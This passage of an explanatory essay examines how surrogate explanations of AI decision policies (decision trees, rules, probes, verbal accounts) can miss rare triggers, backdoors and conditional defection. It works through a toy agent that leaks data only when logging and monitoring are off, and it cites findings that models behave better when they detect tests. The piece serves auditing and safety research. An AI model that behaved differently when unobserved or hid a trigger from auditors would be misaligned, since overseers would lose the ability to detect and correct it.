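# What decision trees, Horn rules, automata, linear probes and verbal explanations hide about a model's decision policy

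## What is an explanation language, and how can one hide a behaviour?

A decision policy maps each situation a model encounters to what the model does in it. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a sequence of actions from rewards. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) gives the two standard forms. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, written π(s) = a. A stochastic policy assigns each state a probability distribution over actions, written π(a|s). When the latest observation is not enough to determine the action, the policy maps the whole history of inputs instead, as with a chatbot, whose next reply depends on the conversation so far.

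Most policies of interest today are neural networks. Anyone with access to a network can print its weights, but Sheh and Monteath (2026) point out in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that the printout is neither understandable nor efficient enough to be useful. So people write summaries. Sheh and Monteath list several uses for these, including correcting faults, predicting behaviour in critical systems, and showing that a system complies with the law. A safety auditor has a narrower aim, which is to know in advance whether there is any situation in which the model does something she would not allow. Many of the summaries she might read are surrogates, simple models that people fit to imitate the complex one and read in its place.

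### Choosing the form before looking

Anyone summarising a policy must first choose an explanation language, which is the set of summaries that a method may output, such as all decision trees of depth five. The vocabulary is the set of named features or symbols from which the method builds those summaries.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) puts this choice into mathematics. An interpretability task there has three parts: a distribution μ over questions about the model, a class E of admissible explanations, and a measure D of how far two answers differ. The error of a candidate explanation e is an average over questions q drawn from μ:

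L(e) = average of D(the model's true answer to q, the answer that e gives to q)

The best explanation is the member of E with the smallest L. Its remaining error, which the paper calls residual risk, comes from the choice of E, so a larger sample does not reduce it. For example, a method that searches only trees of depth five returns a tree of depth five, regardless of the model.

Researchers in inductive logic programming, who build systems that learn logical rules from examples, have long called this choice "language bias". *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* (2025) describes it as the permitted predicates (named properties and relations) and the permitted shapes of rule. Together, these determine which hypotheses the system can consider. Some limit is necessary because the unrestricted space of hypotheses is infinite. But too strong a bias may exclude a good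 solution, according to *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020).

### Five languages

Decision trees are the most common surrogates for learned policies. Saulières counts 17 works that fit them, compared with nine for graphs, five for programs, and two each for rules and equations. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about named features. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it so that each input follows a unique path from the root to a leaf, and the leaf gives the action.

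A Horn rule is an if-then rule with no negated conditions, and its conclusion is either a single fact or a contradiction. An example is "If the caller is a customer and the account is open, give the balance." A summary in this language is a set of Horn rules.

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that moves between them as it reads symbols. In a turnstile, for example, a coin changes the state from locked to unlocked, and a push changes it back. Automata suit policies in which the order of events matters.

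A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's internal activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its output) and compares the sum with a threshold. A researcher might train one to detect whether the network represents a request as harmful.

Verbal explanations are ordinary sentences. A model can give a rationale, which is its stated reason for one decision, or a self-report, which describes its own general behaviour. A person or a second model can also write a description of the model.

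### Exceptions, rare triggers and conditional defection

An exception is a class of cases in which a general rule of the policy does not hold. For example, penguins are an exception to the rule that birds fly. Exceptions can be deliberate and sensible. According to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic released one set of model weights in two forms in June 2026. The general public got Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while a small number of vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5, without the relevant safeguards. Taken as one system, the two forms block such work unless the customer is a vetted partner.

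A rare trigger is a very unlikely input condition that changes what the model does. Similarly, some telephones open a service menu when the owner dials a particular string of digits, and a person could use one for years without learning that the menu exists. A trigger that somebody put into a model on purpose is called a backdoor.

Conditional defection is acting against the people a model serves only when some condition holds, such as being unobserved. A cashier who steals only when the shop camera is broken defects conditionally. There is good evidence that language models do something milder, which is to change their behaviour when they see signs of a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* quotes Anthropic's finding that this model recognised many of its alignment tests as tests and "would generally behave unusually well after making this observation". In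 the experiments of *When Do Language Models Cross the Line* (2026), a notice that an evaluation was under way shifted three risky behaviours toward what looked like the safer side, though for selective underperformance this was a small move toward underperforming. Both results show a policy that depends on whether the input looks like a test. Conditional defection needs a dependence of that sort, though neither result shows a model betraying anyone. A model may also not mention the dependence, as Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 shows significant rates of evaluation awareness and does not always verbalise it.

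These definitions use different criteria, so a single behaviour could satisfy all of them. "Exception" is about the shape of the rule, "rare trigger" is about the probability of the condition, and "conditional defection" is about who gets hurt.

### Four ways for a behaviour to go missing

Suppose a lender's model refuses credit whenever an applicant's two account balances add up to less than 200 euros. This condition simplifies one in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues, 2018), which ranks rule languages for explaining such models from least to most expressive. An auditor summarising the lender's policy can miss things in four ways.

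#### Inexpressible: no summary in the language matches the behaviour

The auditor allows only rules that compare a single balance with a fixed amount, such as "savings below 100". If a balance can take any value, no finite set of these rules reproduces the condition exactly. On a chart with one balance along each axis, the true boundary is a sloping line, which the rules can only approximate with a staircase. Her list includes every feature she needs, but her grammar cannot add two of them together, so she needs a grammar that permits sums rather than more loan records.

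When every feature is true or false, a language has no gaps of this kind exactly when it is complete. Darwiche and Marquis (2011), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, call a language complete if it can express every statement built from the features with "and", "or" and "not". They leave Horn rules off their map because Horn rules are incomplete.

#### Too long: a summary exists, but nobody would read it

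Real balances come in whole cents, so if neither balance can be negative, the staircase has a finite number of steps. The auditor can then match the policy exactly with 20,000 rules, one for each value of the first balance from 0 to 199.99. The rules can express the behaviour, but there are so many of them that it is still hidden for practical purposes.

Darwiche and Marquis also compare languages by succinctness. L₁ is at least as succinct as L₂ if, for some polynomial p, every sentence of size n in L₂ has an equivalent in L₁ of size at most p(n). If no such polynomial exists, a short description in L₂ can become vastly longer when translated into L₁. Much shorter descriptions can already be too complex for human readers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies suggesting that people can mentally simulate only models with a handful of interacting components.

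Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, show that keeping a decision tree small can lower its performance. They turned trained neural policies into trees of up to 1,024 leaves, far more than a person can hold in mind. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the tree's average reward was 5,023, compared with 8,898 for the network, and they suspect the cap on leaves caused the gap. On a lunar-landing task, pruning cut a tree from 1,024 leaves to 33, and its average reward fell from 90 to 74 per cent of the network's, with wide variation around both averages.

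The auditor can look for a more succinct language or summarise less of the policy at a time. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) found in *Understanding surrogate explanations* that a surrogate covering a smaller region has a better trade-off between complexity and fidelity (agreement with the model). Summarising less at a time works if the auditor already knows which region to worry about.

#### Unnamed: the vocabulary has no word for the condition

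Suppose the lender's model also refuses everyone from one postcode, but the auditor's list of features doesn't include postcodes. Even if she allows sums, negations and rules of any length, no combination of balances will mean "lives in that postcode". *Inductive logic programming at 30* gives a similar example, in which a system has to learn a program that returns the last item of a list. It can do so from a few basic relations, including "tail", which gives the list without its first item. If the user forgets to supply "tail", a system that can use only the relations it receives cannot learn that program.

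If the language lacks the postcode only because someone forgot it, adding it is easy. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) discuss a harder case, conditions for which no human word exists. Their example is move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert players, and they argue that the general concept behind it is still not understood. They propose coining new words, and cite work in which researchers extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. They grant that existing words might describe any such concept, even if the description is long and cumbersome. In that case, the description of the behaviour is too long for the auditor's language, and a new word abbreviates it.

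#### Unsampled: the summary could include it, but the method never met the case

Finally, the model refuses everyone over 90. The auditor could state this in one short rule, because age is on her list and her grammar permits "age above 90". But she builds her summary from last year's applications, and nobody over 90 applied. Summaries with and without the age rule fit her records equally well, so she can't tell from the records which is right.

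In this case, the choice of inputs on which to watch the model hides the behaviour, not the explanation language. *Building Rules on Top of Ontologies for the Semantic Web* (2007) separates language bias, which constrains what a learner may write, from search bias, which governs how it searches through what it may write. The choice of inputs is separate from both. The auditor needs applications of a different sort, perhaps invented ones. Sheh and Monteath say that when someone fits an explanation from outside, there is in general no way to know where it deviates from the system, or by how much, except by probing.

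An extraction method can also discard a case that appears in its data. Ringer and Tokic's best-performing pruning method removes the parts of a tree that the agent visits least, then checks that the reward has not dropped too far. This check protects rare branches that the task depends on, but not rare branches that earn no reward, and a hidden misbehaviour could easily be one of these.

#### Why the diagnosis matters

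Each fault needs a different repair, and the repairs can work against one another. A richer grammar or a longer list of features gives the method more candidates to search through. *Inductive logic programming at 30* warns that too weak a language bias can make the search intractable, and that too many irrelevant relations damage learning. An auditor who expands the grammar or features to capture a behaviour therefore makes her method more likely to overlook something it can now express. If she collects more records when the fault lies in the grammar, she only gets a more precise estimate of the wrong explanation.

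### The example agent

A small artificial agent makes it possible to try every explanation language on the same behaviours. The agent answers users' requests and has one behaviour of each kind.

| Behaviour | What it depends on | What the agent does | Possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception | Whether the request is harmful; whether the user is authorised | Refuses harmful requests unless the user is authorised | 4 |
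| Rare trigger | The 20 bits of a code in the request | Complies with anything if the code has one particular value, k | 1,048,576 |
| Conditional defection | Whether logging is on; whether monitoring is on | Leaks data exactly when both are off | 4 |

The agent refuses when H ∧ ¬A (the request is harmful and the user is not authorised), drops all its rules when c = k (the request includes the right code), and leaks when ¬L ∧ ¬M (there is no logging and no monitoring). These three functions are best analysed separately because they would conflict in a single policy. If an unauthorised user sent a harmful request with the right code, the agent should refuse under the first function and comply under the second. Resolving the conflict would require a precedence rule, which would add complications unrelated to the explanation languages.

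Treating the code as 20 separate bits in the trigger is a choice of vocabulary. If the vocabulary included the feature "the code equals k", the trigger would be simpler than the exception. But adding that feature requires already knowing k, and an auditor who knew k would not need the summary.

If every code is equally likely, a request carries the right one with probability 1 in 1,048,576. That figure applies to ordinary users and random testing, but a person who knows the code can send it every time. The probability of the leak also depends on circumstances. "Both off" is one of only four combinations, but it never occurs in a laboratory that always keeps its logging on.

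## Does close agreement with the model show that nothing important is missing?

People who build surrogates usually judge them by fidelity, the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the model give the same answer. A surrogate can get a nearly perfect score and still entirely omit a behaviour that is rare or that never occurs under the test conditions. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) states the usual assumption, that high fidelity "ensures that the extracted decision tree reflects the blackbox model". This is roughly right, but only for what the model does most of the time.

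### Fidelity depends on where the inputs come from

Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, distinguish fidelity on a sample, which anyone can count, from probabilistic fidelity, which is the chance of agreement on a new input x from some distribution D:

fidelity = P(the summary's answer on x = the model's answer on x), with x drawn from D

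If a summary is wrong only on a class of inputs with probability p under D, its fidelity is 1 − p, however bad the model's behaviour is on those inputs. The table applies this formula to three summaries of the example agent, each of which omits one behaviour.

| Summary | What it omits | Fidelity if all inputs are equally likely | Fidelity in another setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It refuses all harmful requests" | The exception for authorised users | 75% | 99.9%, if one request in 1,000 is harmful and comes from an authorised user |
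| "No code changes what it does" | The trigger | 99.9999% | 100%, if every test request carries the same wrong code |
| "It never leaks data" | The leak when logging and monitoring are both off | 75% | 100%, if the laboratory always keeps its logging on |

The fidelity of the summary "It never leaks data" goes from poor to perfect when the distribution of requests changes, even though the agent stays the same, so a fidelity figure means little without the distribution it was measured on. That distribution can also change after the audit. For example, the summary "No code changes what it does" has a fidelity of zero on requests from somebody who knows the code.

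### How many samples it takes to meet a rare behaviour

Suppose an auditor draws n independent inputs, and a behaviour appears on each with probability p. The probability that she never sees it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, she needs (1 − p)ⁿ to be at most 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so she needs about 3/p samples.

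For the agent's code, p is 1 in 1,048,576. An auditor who tries 10,000 random codes misses the right one about 99 per cent of the time, and she needs about 3.1 million tries for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Trying every code once is better, because it takes at most 1,048,576 runs and is certain to find the right one. But she can do this only because she knows that the code has 20 bits and where it sits in the request. Each extra bit doubles the number of runs needed, and a 40-bit code would take about 3.3 trillion random tries for the same 95 per cent chance.

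If an auditor tests n samples and finds no disagreement between the summary and the model, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of disagreement is below about 3/n. For 10,000 samples, that limit is 0.03 per cent. On a service that handles 100 million requests a day, the summary could still be wrong on up to about 30,000 of them.

When the test distribution never contains the trigger, p is zero and no number of samples is enough to find it. This can easily happen by accident, as in the laboratory that always keeps its logging on. It also happens when a model misbehaves only when there is no sign of a test, and all the auditor's tests carry such signs.

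### What an auditor would ask if something could answer

Sampling is a passive way to learn about a model. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, studied learners that ask questions instead. In her framework, called exact learning, the learner tries to identify an unknown set by querying an oracle, an idealised source that always answers correctly. In a membership query, the learner presents a single item and asks whether it belongs to the set. An auditor can do the same by checking what a model does on a particular input. In an equivalence query, the learner presents a whole hypothesis and asks whether it is correct. If it is wrong, the oracle returns a counterexample. For an auditor, this amounts to asking whether a summary of the model is right and, if not, where it fails.

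Angluin illustrates the queries with poker. The unknown set contains every pair of hands in which the first hand beats the second. A learner might propose "all pairs in which the first hand has two or three cards of equal value". The oracle rejects this with a counterexample, a pair of twos losing to a pair of jacks. The learner succeeds only if it stops with a hypothesis that is right about every possible pair of hands.

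An auditor who could make equivalence queries could find the trigger with the first one. She could propose that no code changes what the agent does, and a truthful oracle would have to return k, the only counterexample. With membership queries alone, she has to try codes one at a time. Angluin shows that finding one secret string of n bits can take 2ⁿ − 1 such queries, which is 1,048,575 for the agent. Equivalence queries don't help if every hypothesis has to name a single string, because the oracle can answer a wrong guess by returning that string as the counterexample.

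Anyone who can run a network can answer a membership query about it. *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models* (Blum, Koudijs and colleagues, 2023) points out that equivalence queries are much harder to answer. They are hard even for far simpler models. Deciding whether one decision tree is equivalent to an ensemble of trees is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every case (Vidal and Ferry, 2026, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*).

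Practitioners therefore use a substitute that Angluin describes in the same paper. The learner draws random inputs and compares its hypothesis with the model on each. Any disagreement serves as the counterexample, and if there is none, the learner proceeds as if the oracle had said yes. A hypothesis that is wrong with probability ε or more survives q samples with probability at most (1 − ε)^q. A learner that tests many hypotheses gets many chances to accept a bad one, so Angluin raises the number of samples each time. The i-th test uses this many, rounded up:

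qᵢ = (1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + i × ln 2)

This keeps the total chance of accepting a bad hypothesis below δ. With ε at 1 per cent and δ at 5 per cent, the learner's first test takes 369 samples and its tenth takes 993.

The result is now "probably approximately correct" (PAC) instead of exact. Angluin takes this criterion from Valiant (1984). With probability at least 1 − δ, the hypothesis disagrees with the model on less than ε of the distribution. The hypothesis can therefore miss any behaviour rarer than ε and still meet the guarantee.

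Angluin's example of this is almost the same as the agent's trigger. A learner has to identify one secret n-bit string from random strings, each labeled as secret or not. By her argument, about 3,400 samples are enough for a 20-bit string, with the same ε and δ as before. If the secret string is not among them, the learner names any string it hasn't seen. When all strings are equally likely, this answer is almost certainly wrong. It still meets the guarantee, because the wrong string and the right one are both so rare that confusing them hardly affects the error. A summary could therefore have a valid PAC guarantee and still give an auditor the wrong code.

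In practice, ε can be large. Ozaki and colleagues extracted trees from four language models of the BERT family, which fill in blanks in sentences. They recorded whether each model preferred "he" or "she" in sentences that gave a person's period of birth, location and occupation. They calculated that they needed between 124 and 546 samples, depending on the size of the tree and the number of errors they tolerated. They could then be 90 per cent confident that a tree disagreed with its model on at most 20 per cent of inputs. But each of the eight occupations accounted for an eighth of the possible sentences. If all sentences are equally likely, a tree could be wrong on every sentence about a nurse and stay within the guarantee. The link between nurses and "she" was in fact the most frequent rule in their trees, but the guarantee did not ensure that. The template also allows only 360 sentences,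 fewer than the largest sample, so they could have tested each model on all of them and measured the disagreement exactly.

The usual sample bounds also assume that the explanation language contains a summary that matches the model. *Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models* (2021) warns that the number of samples these bounds prescribe yields a summary close to the best one in the language, but that best summary may not be close to the model. The residual risk is the gap between the best summary and the model.

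### What the missing few per cent can contain

A surrogate can miss something important in a model's behaviour even when nobody has hidden anything there. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) tested this on models that predict quantities such as costs and house prices. For each dataset, Eshbaugh fitted a linear model directly to the data, trained a neural network on the same data, and then fitted a second linear model, the surrogate, to the network's outputs. Exact agreement is a poor measure for continuous outputs, so fidelity here is R², the proportion of the variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

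In Eshbaugh's test on medical insurance costs, the surrogate had a fidelity of 0.92 to the network. Measured against the actual costs, the network had an R² of 0.87, a plain linear model 0.78 and the surrogate 0.67. So the surrogate reproduced most of the network's predictions but none of its advantage over the much simpler linear model.

Some of that shortfall probably comes from the network. If both linear models are least-squares fits on the same inputs, they can differ only when the network's errors contain a linear trend, which the surrogate reproduces. But no linear surrogate could have kept the network's advantage, because all of that advantage comes from the nonlinear part of its predictions, which is in the 8 per cent that the surrogate failed to reproduce.

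Eshbaugh also trained models on California house prices, using only the middle 80 per cent of areas by income. Fidelity was about 0.65 there but fell to 0.289 in the poorest tenth, and an auditor who measured it only in the middle would have missed this drop. In the richest tenth, fidelity stayed about the same even though the network's typical error rose from 0.519 to 0.927 and the surrogate's predictions became more accurate than the network's. An auditor could not have detected from fidelity that the network had become unreliable there.

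These networks are small, and the study is about accuracy rather than misbehaviour. A safety auditor wants to know what the model does even when it is wrong, so she has less reason than Eshbaugh to mind a surrogate reproducing the network's mistakes. The result for the poorest tenth matters more to her, because the surrogate no longer described the network well there.

### Agreement for the wrong reason

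A summary can also agree with the model on every input in the data and still misstate what the model depends on. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) proves this with two features, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal in the data. The model outputs yes when x₂ is at least zero, and the summary outputs yes when x₁ is at least zero, so fidelity is perfect. If x₂ is something the model should not use, such as race, the summary hides that the model uses it.

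The same thing could happen with the example agent. Suppose a single switch turns off both logging and monitoring. The summary "It leaks when logging is off" matches the agent's behavior until somebody turns off logging alone.

Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested whether such summaries would mislead people, using decisions about bail. They asked 47 law students which of 37 features a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or reoffend. The students clearly favored excluding race and gender, and the features they most wanted it to use were previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students most wanted. The model was itself a readable set of rules, so they could show it directly to some participants.

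In the main study, 41 of the students each saw either the model's actual rules or one of three summaries, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the participant saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Summary with race, gender and the two wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Summary with none of these four features | 97.3% | 70% |
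| Summary with the two wanted features, without race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

The groups had only about ten people each, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between the top two rows and the bottom two is hard to attribute to chance. The difference appeared even though the researchers had told participants that the explanations were only correlational. The summary that revealed the problem had the highest fidelity, but it beat the most persuasive one by just 0.7 percentage points, and few auditors would reject a summary over a difference that small.

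In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) measured how much this kind of deception, explaining an unfair model with a fairer-looking one, reduces fidelity. They call it fairwashing. They searched for the most faithful summaries under a limit on unfairness, measured as gaps between groups in predictions or error rates. On four datasets, linear summaries with less than half the model's unfairness kept fidelity above 92, 96, 81 and 90 per cent.

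The 81 per cent comes from criminal records in Florida, where the models' gaps were largest, at 14 to 31 percentage points. The 90 per cent comes from credit data, where the gaps never exceeded 4 points. The deception therefore seems easiest when there is little unfairness to hide. But the summaries also worked on people outside the group they were built for, and on other models. Aïvodji and colleagues conclude that changes in fidelity alone will not reliably expose a manipulated summary. They suggest computing the whole range of unfairness among high-fidelity summaries, since a wide range shows that someone could have picked a flattering one. A more recent paper, *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), lists several such checks and says that fairwashing cannot, in general, be eliminated.

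Later user studies have turned to explanations that language models write for individual answers. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) gave 205 people 40 questions, each with an AI's answer and explanation. Thirty of the answers were wrong. When participants said they were relying on the explanation, their average trust was 4.53 out of 7 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. When they said they were relying on their own knowledge, it was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

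In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had high-school graduates judge answers to exam problems that were too hard for most of them. Half the answers were wrong. Participants accepted 57.3 per cent of the answers when they saw no explanation and 66 per cent when they saw an argument for the answer. Those who saw arguments both for and against it also accepted 57.3 per cent, but their judgements were more accurate than those made with no explanation (60.4 per cent compared with 53.8). This evidence is weak, with 25 people in each group, and it is mixed. Participants who saw the model's full reasoning were also 60.4 per cent accurate, and the share of accepted answers that were wrong was highest with no explanation.

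### What fidelity is good for, and what each repair requires

Many users of a surrogate only want to know what the model typically does, and fidelity is the right measure for them. About 10,000 random samples are enough to estimate fidelity to within one percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence, however many possible inputs there are. But a sample of that size misses the agent's code 99 per cent of the time.

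Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, found a similar split between tasks. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied the number of queries, the size of the auditing network and its access to the model's internals. More queries and computing power helped more than access did in estimating the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. But access to the internals was decisive in detecting that a developer had replaced the model's response to an input with its response to a different one.

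An auditor who cares about rare harms can give them more weight when she measures a summary's error. Lakkaraju and Bastani define that error as the average of any loss function that compares the summary's answer with the model's, and counting every mismatch as 1 is just the simplest choice. When the summary predicts a refusal but the model complies, she could count the mismatch as 10,000 ordinary errors. If the agent would refuse every request without the trigger, omitting the trigger from the summary then adds about 0.01 to the error instead of about 0.000001. To set the weights, she has to know beforehand which mistakes are dangerous and roughly how much worse they are than ordinary ones, though she doesn't need to know the trigger. But the weight has an effect only if her sample includes a request with the right code, and she still needs about 3/p samples to find one.

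She can also measure fidelity separately on chosen regions. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) did this for subgroups of people in four datasets and found gaps in fidelity of up to 7 per cent, which a single overall score would hide. For the agent, she could test the summary "It never leaks data" with logging and monitoring each on or off. The summary would be wrong only when both are off, so four runs would expose the leak, even if that rarely happens in normal use. She must already suspect that logging and monitoring matter, and be able to turn them off. This method doesn't help with the code, because she would have to choose the code itself as the region to test.

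Lakkaraju and Bastani tried something similar with the six law students who had not taken part in the main study. These students already knew that race and gender were worth asking about, and they could explore different explanations of the bail model, including how it treated defendants of a particular race or gender. Only one of them trusted the model.

Vidal and Ferry describe a stricter option, in which the surrogate must match the model on every input in a region instead of on a sample. For ensembles of decision trees, an algorithm can build the smallest tree that reproduces the ensemble exactly, either everywhere or only within a chosen region. The auditor needs full access to the model, and the model must be one that such an algorithm can handle. If she can't cover all inputs, she must decide beforehand which ones are plausible enough to include. That decision could easily exclude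 a backdoor, since whoever plants one has good reason to choose a trigger that no ordinary user would send.

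## What do decision trees leave out?

In a decision tree, each input follows a single path of tests from the root to a leaf, which gives the action. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) reads each path as a rule whose conditions are the test results on that path. For the example agent's exception, the root tests whether the request is harmful. If it is harmless, the agent complies. Otherwise, a second test checks whether the user is authorised, and the agent complies only if they are. This tree has three leaves and a depth of two (the largest number of tests on any path). The agent's defection fits in a tree of the same shape, which tests logging and then monitoring and has one leaf marked "leak".

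Both trees are exact, and an auditor can read either in seconds. To learn whether the agent ever leaks, she looks for a leaf with that action and reads the path back to the root. This works only if the tree has such a leaf, and it might not for several reasons.

### How a network becomes a tree

Most methods grow a tree from the top by greedy splitting. The algorithm takes a sample of inputs labelled with the network's answers, tries every available test at the root, keeps the one that best separates the answers, and repeats this on each branch. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes CART as the most common algorithm of this kind. CART scores a test by Gini impurity, which Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Universal guarantees for decision tree induction via a higher-order splitting criterion*, write for yes-or-no answers as

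G(p) = 4p(1 − p)

Here p is the share of "yes" answers among the inputs at a node. Impurity is 0 when all the answers are the same and 1 when they are evenly split. The gain of a test is the impurity before it minus the average impurity of its two branches. When the tree stops growing, each leaf gets the most common answer among its inputs.

For the agent's exception, one of the four combinations leads to a refusal, so the impurity at the root is 0.75. Testing for harm produces one branch with no refusals (impurity 0) and one where half the cases are refusals (impurity 1). Their average impurity is 0.5, so the gain is 0.25. For the trigger, the fraction p of codes that match is 1 in 1,048,576, and testing any one bit of the code gains 4p², or about 0.000000000004. With a complete table of codes, the algorithm would still find the trigger bit by bit. But if a sample contains the right code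 only once, almost any feature, even one unrelated to the code, separates that request from about half of the others.

In the 1990s, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced an algorithm called Trepan that makes better use of the network. Ordinary tree learning runs short of examples further down, because every split divides the sample. Trepan can invent inputs that satisfy all the conditions on a path and query the network about them, and it considers at least 1,000 inputs before each split. It always expands the node with the highest value of

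reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is measured on those inputs alone. With a limit of 15 tests per tree, fidelity on four datasets ranged from 86 to 96 per cent.

This formula gives rare behaviour a low priority, and the stopping rule can leave it out of the tree altogether. Trepan turns a node into a leaf once it is 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of the node's inputs get the same answer. By the 3/p rule, about 60 answers that all agree are enough to reach that confidence. For the agent's trigger, Trepan would almost certainly stop at the root and return a single leaf labelled "no code changes what it does".

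Trepan's chance of finding the leak depends on how it generates inputs. It samples each feature separately, at the frequency found in the training data. If logging and monitoring are each sometimes off in the data, but never both at once, Trepan can still generate inputs with both off. But it would miss the leak if those inputs made up less than 5 per cent of the total. If logging was always on in the data, Trepan would never generate such inputs.

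*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) extended distillation to policies that act over many steps. A small mistake can take a tree into situations that the network never visits, so the training data has to include them. The paper's algorithm, VIPER, runs the current tree, records the situations it reaches, labels each with the network's action, and fits a new tree to all the data so far. It also samples situations in proportion to how much reward would be lost by taking the worst available action instead of following the network.

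On the video game Pong, a VIPER tree of 769 nodes got a perfect score, while plain imitation needed 7,967 nodes. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, could not reproduce this advantage; in their tests, the two methods gave about equally good trees at any given size. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are larger than their performance requires, so a large tree doesn't prove that the policy is complicated.

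VIPER's weighting suits games, where the reward covers everything that matters, better than it suits safety audits. When every action in a situation earns the same reward, VIPER gives that situation zero weight and leaves it out of the training data. If leaks don't affect the agent's reward, the situations in which the agent leaks could easily be among those left out.

### Proving things about a tree

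Software can check a tree exhaustively, which is its main advantage over a network. Bastani and colleagues distilled a policy for a simplified Pong into a tree with 31 nodes. The tree played perfectly in their trials, but a logic solver found a starting position near the edge from which the paddle oscillates and can miss the ball. They added one test at the top of the tree to handle this case, and the solver then proved that the tree never loses. Each check took about five seconds. They also calculated how far an input can move before the action changes, which took under three seconds per input for a Pong tree. For a comparable network, a specialised verifier took between 12 and 649 seconds on four inputs and ran for an hour on a fifth without finishing.

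These proofs apply only to the tree. The original network did not make the mistake that the solver found, and the researchers could not tell whether it made others. This doesn't matter if somebody deploys the tree instead of the network, but an auditor who uses the tree as a surrogate needs a way to show that the result also holds for the network.

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, tried to do this for teams of simulated drones. Their trees agreed with the networks on 97.9 per cent of decisions, and a model checker put the chance of a collision in a 200-step episode at 0.3 per cent. In the worst case, every disagreement between tree and network could cause a collision, which gives this limit for the network:

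0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2

The researchers acknowledge that this limit is useless, because a probability cannot exceed 1. They therefore ran the networks for 10,000 episodes and found collisions in 0.2 per cent of them. This is good evidence that collisions are rare when drones start in random positions, as these did, but it is not a proof. They warn that clustered or adversarial starting positions could give different results.

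### How many leaves a trigger needs

Suppose that every feature is true or false and all combinations are equally likely. Each new test on a path halves the remaining inputs, so a leaf that follows d tests contains 2⁻ᵈ of them all. Every leaf in a tree of depth five therefore contains at least 1/32 of the inputs. The leaf that contains the agent's right code also contains at least 32,767 wrong ones, and the majority determines its label.

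A tree can isolate the 20-bit code with a path of 20 tests. It tests one bit at a time and exits to a "no change" leaf at the first mismatch, so it needs only 21 leaves. A cap of 100 leaves would allow this tree, but a depth cap of 19 or less would rule it out. An unusually deep leaf can therefore be a clue to a trigger.

Other triggers need far more leaves. Suppose the agent drops its rules whenever a code in the request matches a session number, and each of these fields has n bits. The path to any "match" leaf must test all 2n bits, because flipping an untested bit would break the match but still lead to the same leaf. Each "match" leaf is therefore reached by exactly one input. There are 2ⁿ matching pairs, so the tree needs at least 2ⁿ leaves.

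The trigger can be stated in words as "the two fields match". With 10-bit fields, a tree needs 1,024 leaves for the matches alone, so a leaf for anything else puts it over the 1,024-leaf cap that Ringer and Tokic used. A tree that omits the trigger still has a fidelity of 99.9 per cent, because random fields match about once in 1,000 requests.

Parity, whether the number of ones among n bits is odd or even, is harder still. The proof in *Lecture Notes on Evasiveness of Graph Properties* uses the same idea of an untested bit. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so every path must test all n bits before reaching a leaf. Each leaf then holds one input, so the tree needs 2ⁿ leaves, or 1,048,576 for 20 bits. *On (Simple) Decision Tree Rank* (2022) also gives the figure of 2ⁿ.

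At any leaf with an untested bit, half the inputs are odd and half are even, so even a tree of depth 19 has a fidelity of exactly 50 per cent on parity. A few dozen random samples would show an auditor that her tree was wrong about parity, but no readable tree would be right. A tree with 21 leaves can represent the agent's code, but her samples would almost never include it.

### When no single test helps

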